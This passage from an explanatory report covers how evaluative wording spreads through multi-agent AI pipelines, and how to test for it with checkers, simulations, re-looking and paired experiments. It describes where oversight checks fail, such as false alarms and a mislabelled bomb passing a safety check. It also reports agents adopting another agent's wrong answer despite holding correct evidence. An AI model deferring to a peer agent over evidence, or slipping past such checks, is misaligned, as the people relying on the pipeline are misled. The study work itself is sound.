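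A captioning model similarly can't describe everything in a four-minute video and may not know which details matter. Asking it "Did he touch the door handle?" is useful if it can still consult the recording, but it may guess if it has only its own caption.

### Fixed rules

Maat is a commercial program that checks messages between agents against fixed rules, without using a language model. An engineer first records limits, approved names and required fields. The program compares each message with them and can stop the workflow before the next agent reads it. In one simulated insurance claim, it stopped a payment of €1,310 because the correct amount was €810.

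In *Maat*, Elina (2026) tested the program in six simulated workflows with faults planted in the data. Elina works for the company that makes Maat, but reports its problems in detail. A hand review of all 94 halts found that 45 had stopped a planted fault, 13 had stopped a real fault that nobody had planted, and one had correctly referred a case for review. The other 35, or 37%, were false alarms. When Elina counted the false alarms as failed work, four of the six workflows scored lower with Maat than without it. When Elina left out the runs with false alarms, scores rose by 8% to 29% in five workflows and hardly changed in the sixth.

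Of the 35 false alarms, 22 concerned the kind of information in the doorway record's `source` field. Data left over from earlier trials had put Maat in its strictest mode, which requires a source for each message. Maat looked for the source in only one place, but the agents had supplied it elsewhere. Another eight false alarms occurred because Maat treated a legitimate empty answer, such as no known allergies, as missing information. Elina has since fixed these faults and rechecked the saved outputs, but has not reported new live runs.

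A fixed rule can block any police call that the resident hasn't confirmed, which prevents a loaded caption from causing an unauthorised call. It can't determine whether a man is behaving suspiciously, so a false caption that breaks no rule will still pass.

The system also needs a procedure for messages that fail a check. In one design from *Signed but Not Safe*, a language model compares the proposed decision with the user's requirements. If it finds a violation, the system tries once to repair the decision. If the new decision also fails, the system takes no action. That is reasonable for a purchase that can wait, but not for an urgent message such as a break-in alert.

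### Testing the plan and looking again

The household robot's plan to put milk on top of the fridge passed its check because every action was possible. To catch such errors, *PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) builds a simulation of the room from the robot's map and runs the plan in it. The simulator reports impossible actions, and GPT-5 checks the simulated room before and after the plan against the user's request. In one test, it reported that a bell pepper was still on top of a cooler instead of inside it.

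The researchers gave each planner five tasks and ran each task five times. After up to five rounds of feedback, success rose from 24% to 88% for GPT-5, from 8% to 48% for GPT-5 Mini and from 0% to 12% for GPT-5 Nano. The researchers didn't compare this with giving the planners extra attempts without feedback. Building the simulation of a scene with about 30 objects took about five minutes with ready-made 3D models and about an hour with newly generated ones. That would be slow for a kitchen where people keep moving things.

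The simulation also repeats any mistake in the map, so PerceptTwin can catch a bad plan based on an accurate description but can't detect a wrong description. For a safety test, the researchers labelled a plastic toy as a bomb in the map and asked the robot to take it to a laptop and activate it. GPT-5 rated the resulting plans unsafe, which was right for a bomb but not for a toy. If the map had labelled a real bomb as a toy, the same check could have approved the plan.

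A robot can catch that kind of error by looking at the scene again. Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception*, had a vision-language model check before each action that the conditions for it held, and check afterwards that the action had worked. For each condition, the model answered five differently worded yes-or-no questions about the same image, and the system took the majority answer. If the answers conflicted or the view was poor, the robot moved and looked again.

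In 100 trials of household tasks, the robot succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 76% and 69% for two earlier systems. In simulations with planted failures, average success was 66.5% with both checks, 53.0% with only the check after each action and 41.5% with only the check before each action. The check after each action probably did better partly because the researchers made grasping and cutting fail half the time, and those failures are visible only after the action.

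The robot also did better when the vision-language model answered questions about visible facts, such as "Is the robot holding the cup?", than when it judged whether an action had succeeded or was possible. Similarly, the doorway agent should ask whether the man's hand is on the door handle rather than whether he is behaving suspiciously. Asking five times helps with unreliable wording, but all five answers can be wrong if the image is misleading.

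*RSure-Agent* (2026) applies similar checks to the output of tools that analyse satellite images. When an output failed a check, the system asked for more evidence in over 90% of tasks. On all three tests, fewer wrong outputs affected the final result. The system could still miss an omission. In one example, it accepted an average of images from June to August although the September data were missing.

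### Access to the original source

A check is more useful while the message still contains details that someone can verify. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) gives an example in which an agent reports a company's cost of goods as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. Later agents can turn such a figure into a confident narrative that no longer includes it. Checking only the final output lowered the share of false claims that survived from 60.7% to 58.4%. These agents had no access to the source documents. A caption that includes "four minutes at the door" is likewise easier to check than a summary that replaces this detail with "a security concern".

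An agent that has the original source can check a description against it. In Wang and Mannby's study, strong models stopped repeating a misled worker's conclusions once they had the original text. However, in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), a receiving agent with enough evidence to answer correctly sometimes cited that evidence accurately and still adopted the other agent's wrong answer.

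*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 90% of the failed runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system, the agents didn't use available evidence against the error. The figure covers only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents use such evidence successfully.

Long sources also take more reasoning to read. When Chu and Shen gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete table with 1,024 entries, it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. When they allowed it more reasoning, it answered all 25. An engineer who attaches the full recording to a caption should also give the agent enough room to reason through it.

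### Why not delete every evaluative word?

Deleting all judgements would remove justified doubts and blockers, including the stop label that prevented forbidden actions in Sun and colleagues' tests, although it would be simpler than most of these checks. Xavier and colleagues' definition of stigmatising language includes phrasing that questions a patient's credibility, so a detector that followed it might flag "claims to have stopped drinking" even if a blood test had given the clinician good reason for doubt.

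A deletion is safe if it removes no fact, makes no statement more certain and permits no new action. "Suspicious" can be deleted from the doorway record because the observations remain. Deleting the low confidence about Tuesday's visitor would make a statement more certain, and deleting the restriction on calling the police would permit a new action, so both have to stay. If a caption says only "a man is loitering", "loitering" has to stay until someone replaces it with what the man did.

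The table matches each failure with a remedy that researchers have tested. The tasks and measures differ, so the results don't show which remedy is best.

| Failure | Remedy tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A weak model loses facts as it passes on a message | Fixed JSON fields, or prose with an instruction to be exact | About 75% and 82% of facts left after six steps (Zeng) |
| Praise hides a tool's limits | Labelled fields | A small model picked the capable tool in 75% of trials instead of 49% (Wang) |
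| A note contains stigmatising language | Detection by a language model | Caught 94% of stigmatising notes but flagged 53% of clean ones (Xavier and colleagues) |
| A hostile note reduces a patient's treatment | Neutral rewriting | Helped less than longer reasoning (Huang and colleagues) |
| A message is unclear or incomplete | Clarifying questions | Average accuracy rose by 3.3 to 3.5 points (Lin and colleagues) |
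| A summary drops a rule | Storing the rule outside the summary | No violations in seven models (Chen) |
| An answer hides the sender's doubt | Describing the doubt in words | Doubt became easier to predict, but the effect on actions is unknown (Shi and colleagues) |
| A value breaks a known rule | Fixed rules on message contents | 58 of 94 halts stopped real faults, and 35 were false alarms (Elina) |
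| A plan runs but misses the goal | Testing it in a simulation | GPT-5's success rose from 24% to 88% (Gauthier and colleagues) |
| The scene has changed or an action has failed | Looking before and after each action | 88% success, against 76% and 69% for earlier systems (Oloo and colleagues) |
| Another agent reports a false conclusion | Access to the original text | Strong models repeated none of the errors, against 751 of 757 without the text (Wang and Mannby) |

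## How can a pipeline be tested for these effects?

Researchers tested the remedies in that table on different tasks, so the published numbers can't be used to rank them. An engineer can still compare them on one pipeline by running the same matched pairs through it with and without each remedy. They have to record both the messages and the endpoint actions, because Sun and colleagues' stricter instructions stopped the forbidden actions but left nearly all the handoffs damaged.

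### Preparing the pairs

It is best to start with captions from the pipeline's own captioning model and list the facts in each one: who was there, for how long, and what they did. The neutral version states those facts, and the loaded version adds one evaluative word. For example, in "A man in a dark jacket stands at the front door for four minutes", the tester could change "stands" to "stands suspiciously".

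People should compare the two versions before giving either to a model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two authors checked that each paraphrase of a gain or loss scenario kept the same numbers and constraints. Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, used outside judges. For each of 480 image-caption pairs, three people compared the original with a version in which either the image or the caption had been slightly changed. A majority found both versions acceptable in 97.3% of pairs and had no preference in 96.6%.

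"Acceptable" is a loose standard, though. Some of those captions called an ordinary bed "American" or "African", which the photo may not support. For the doorway test, a stricter check would be to ask people to list any fact that appears in only one version, without telling them what the test is about.

A single adverb may also behave unusually, so the test should use several. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested how instructions ranging from prohibitive to permissive affect manipulation by language models. Each instruction had two extra wordings, which were checked to make sure that none mentioned rewards or penalties, since the paper tested those separately. On a bargaining task, the effect was similar with all three wordings (slopes of 0.095, 0.092 and 0.078).

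### Running the test

The agent should read each caption in a fresh session, so that one visitor doesn't affect its view of the next. The tester should randomize the order of the captions, because a company can change a hosted model during the test, and vary the order of any options the agent sees. The agent should get its normal prompt, with no mention of an experiment, since mentioning one was enough to produce a large framing effect in Bose's study.

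The tester also has to decide in advance what counts as the same action. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs by six models and found that agents reliably chose the same tools in the same order but varied the details they passed to those tools. Two alerts with different text should therefore normally count as the same action. If it matters whether the resident reads "visitor" or "suspicious man", the tester can record the alert's text as a separate outcome.

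### An example with 200 pairs

Suppose the doorway agent reads 200 invented pairs, once in each version, with these results:

| | Loaded: alert | Loaded: no alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: alert | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Neutral: no alert | 40 | 136 | 176 |
| Total | 58 | 142 | 200 |

The agent alerts the resident in 12% of neutral cases and 29% of loaded ones, so the wording effect is 17 percentage points. The decision differs in 46 pairs, a flip rate of 23%.

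McNemar's test uses only those 46 pairs. If the word had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and we would expect about 23 in each direction. The test statistic is

> (40 − 6)² / (40 + 6) = 1156 / 46 ≈ 25

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If the word had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 6 would occur about three times in ten million. The 95% confidence interval for the wording effect is about 11 to 23 points, so the effect is clearly real but its size is uncertain.

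Using pairs reduces the number of items a test needs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard and found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many items as a formula for separate samples would require. But the pairs have to be independent. Ten captions of the same man on the same evening provide much less evidence than captions of ten different visitors.

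### How many flips are due to chance?

The 23% includes flips that would have happened without the evaluative word. To estimate how many, the tester has to run the pipeline twice on the same neutral captions and count the flips between runs, then do the same with the loaded captions.

Identical inputs can produce many flips. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge which of two models gave the better answer to each of 500 prompts. An unchanged rerun altered 21.2% of the outcomes, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. The overall score moved by only about one point because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Such changes also cancel out when calculating a wording effect, but a flip rate counts them all.

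An agent can also act differently when it is given the same text twice. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients. Its action differed between two runs of the same case 8.7% of the time on average, ranging from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The least stable model therefore changed its action about as often with identical text as the doorway agent did between neutral and loaded captions.

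It seems natural to subtract the neutral captions' rerun flips from the flips between versions, but this can hide a real effect. For an action that the agent either takes or doesn't, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

> expected flip rate = average rerun flip rate of the two versions + (change in probability)²

Suppose the agent alerts with probability 0.6 for one neutral caption and 0.8 for its loaded partner. Two runs of the neutral caption differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and two runs of the loaded one differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A neutral run and a loaded run are expected to differ 44% of the time, which is the average of those two rates (40%) plus only 4 points from the 20-point effect (0.2²). Because 44% is lower than 48%, a tester who reran only the neutral caption could conclude that the loaded word had no effect.

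Rerunning both versions can also show how the effect is distributed across captions. If the rerun flip rate in the 200-pair test averages 6%, the remaining 17 percentage points are consistent with a word that decides the outcome for 34 captions and has no effect on the rest. An engineer could then look for what those 34 have in common. If the rerun flip rate averages 20%, the remaining 3 points are consistent with a word that makes an alert about 17 points more likely for every caption, since 0.17² is about 0.03.

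A tester can reduce the randomness, but this can change the system being tested. At temperature zero, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer gave the same answers across repeated runs, but a hosted model's answers still varied. Taking the majority answer from five runs reduced the main model's disagreement between runs by 39%. But if the real agent decides after one run, the tester should measure single runs.

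### A control for harmless changes

Reruns measure how much the agent varies when the text is identical, but models also respond to edits that shouldn't matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1's answer changed in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the answer changed in 14.1%. Without the paraphrase comparison, the 14.9% would look like evidence of gender bias.

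They also revisited an earlier study of medical advice, using two Llama models. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated sampling did, but 12 of those 14 showed no clear effect beyond that of a paraphrase. On one question, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of text changed by paraphrasing rose from 5% to 60%.

The doorway test therefore needs a third caption with an equally small, harmless edit, such as "currently stands". If adding "currently" raised alerts by 3 points, the judgement in "suspiciously" would account for about 14 of the 17 points. Some effects remain after this control. In tests by Hwang and colleagues, value-laden descriptions flipped many more decisions than paraphrases did, and descriptions stressing short-term consequences flipped about 9 points more.

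No paraphrase is guaranteed to preserve meaning, as Yang, Levy and colleagues acknowledge. If the control paraphrase changes the meaning, the test will tend to underestimate the effect of the evaluative word.

### Why is a caption score not enough?

Scoring the captions without running the agent would take less work. One of the better methods is the CaptionQA test described earlier, in which a second model answers questions about an image after reading only its caption. Yang, Liu and colleagues wrote 33,027 questions about 657 images of everyday scenes, documents, products and robot tasks. GPT-5 answered about 98% correctly when it saw the images, but the second model scored about 9 percentage points lower using only GPT-5's captions. The loss was largest on robot tasks, at 13.8 points for GPT-5 and 29.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models are no longer current, but the results show how much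 an agent can lose by relying on captions.

Models that answer about equally well from images can also write captions that differ greatly in usefulness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the small open model LLaVA-OneVision-7B were 1.1 points apart when they answered from the images and 17.2 points apart when the reader used their captions. Telling models which topics to cover usually made the captions less useful than asking for long ones. The models tended to fill in the list like a form, as Mokhtari and colleagues' model did with its list of weapons.

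CaptionQA has 69 question subcategories, including colour, position, human activity and invented objects. None of them covers judgements that the captioning model adds, so the test would miss the word that caused the extra alerts in the 200-pair example.

Yang, Liu and colleagues estimate that extending the method to a new subject area takes about a day of human work and $40 to $60 in model fees. A version for doorway recordings could include the question "Is the visitor dangerous?", with "cannot answer" as the right response when the recording doesn't show whether they are. That would test whether a reader adopts the caption's judgement, but not whether it would act on that judgement by, for example, calling the police.

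Other automatic scores respond to evaluative words, but not in a way that makes them reliable detectors. Agarwal and colleagues tested five programs that rate how well a caption fits an image. One of them, CLIPScore, compares numerical representations of the two. The researchers added adjectives to simple captions such as "There is a bed" and measured the typical change in the score:

| Added adjective | Change in CLIPScore |
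|---|---|
| "American" or "European" | about +1% |
| "African" | about −7% |
| "cheap" | about +2% |
| "expensive" | about −6% |

The other programs, including a judge built on GPT-5, showed the same pattern, mostly with smaller changes. It also appeared in human-written captions, where the word "African" lowered CLIPScore by about 5% compared with "American" or "European".

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the lower scores can't be a simple penalty for claims the image doesn't support, because "American bed" and "African bed" are equally unsupported. They also found that words tended to lower the score more when CLIP, the model behind the score, represents them as more negative (a correlation of about 0.7). Some of the difference may reflect what is typical in the models' training photos. The price words are harder to interpret, because a bed can look cheap in a photo.

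These shifts are large enough to affect which captioning model an engineer chooses. When two systems' CLIPScores differed by only 0.7%, cultural adjectives reversed their ranking in about 16% of cases and economic ones in about 12%. A captioning model trained to raise such a score could learn to use some adjectives more than others for reasons unrelated to the image.

### Predicting how errors spread

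A test of the whole pipeline doesn't show which agent passes a mistake on. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) introduces REPA, which measures each agent's response separately and uses the results to predict the effect on the final output.

They run the same task with and without an added error, and a model scores how much each agent's input and output change, from 0 to 1. REPA then fits two sets of weights for each agent, A and M:

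> change in input = A × changes in what the agent receives
>
> change in output = M × change in input

REPA combines these responses along every route through the system to predict the final change. In an invented case with one route and one kind of error, a caption changes by 0.8, a summariser passes on half of that, and the final agent passes on 60% of what it receives. The predicted change is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. Wu and colleagues also track a fault from one component to the next, but their edge weights count successful attacks instead of measuring the size of a change.

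Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six ways of connecting agents, using three Qwen models. The rank correlation between its predictions and the measured responses averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the final output directly from the added error. REPA was much better at ranking the systems by how strongly they responded than at predicting the size of the response. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, only slightly below the regression's 0.25 to 0.26.

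The experiments also show why a shared caption is risky. When every agent that read the task received the same false fact, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it.

REPA's four error channels cover factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to the source, and irrelevance to the task, but not evaluative wording. If two captions state the same facts and both score zero on all four channels, REPA will predict no change in the output, even if the agent calls the police after one and ignores the other. The scoring model might count the word "suspiciously" as unfaithful to the recording, but GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed less consistently on faithfulness than on the other channels.

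Researchers could add a channel for evaluative wording and fit it on matched pairs, though Yu and colleagues haven't tested such a channel. Researchers would also need to measure actions, because REPA predicts changes in content. The scoring should be blind, unlike in the prediction experiments, where the scoring model received information about the added error and an instruction to ignore it.

### What could make the results misleading?

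The doorway test can take its main result from the log, because the agent either sends an alert or doesn't. If the outcome depends on free text, such as whether an alert makes the visitor sound dangerous, the test needs a model judge, and the choice of judge can affect the result. Yorke measured agreement between judges on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-4.1 scored 0.435 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.549 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.763 with its own reruns.

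A judge can become more consistent without becoming better. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without reasoning, reruns changed 5.6% of outcomes instead of 21.2%, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. If a judge is used to check whether captions are loaded, people should review at least a sample of its decisions, because *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) found that judges can change their verdict on whether a passage is biased when the text contains noise that doesn't alter its meaning.

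Invented scenes can exaggerate the effect of wording. If a tester picks only borderline visitors, the effect will probably be larger than it would be with ordinary visitors. Small test sets also give unreliable estimates. Bellibatlu and colleagues first estimated their agent's rerun flip rate at 13.6% from four patients, then at 8.7% from 16.

The number of extra alerts the resident gets also depends on how often the captioning model uses the word, so the tester needs to count the word in real captions as well as measure the agent's response to it. If the model writes "suspiciously" in 5% of captions and the word raises the alert rate for those captions by 17 percentage points, it adds fewer than one alert per 100 captions.

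Results from small models may not apply to stronger ones. In Yang, Levy and colleagues' medical tests, only expressive language, such as "really" and exclamation marks, had a significant effect beyond that of paraphrasing, and it did so on an 8-billion-parameter model but not on the 70-billion-parameter version. But size is generally a poor guide to how a model will behave. The two smallest models of known size in Bellibatlu and colleagues' study had the lowest and highest rerun flip rates, and in Wang's tool tests, GPT-5.4-mini responded more strongly to a superlative than the smaller nano did. It is safest to test the model that will make the decisions, and to repeat the test whenever that model or the captioning model changes.
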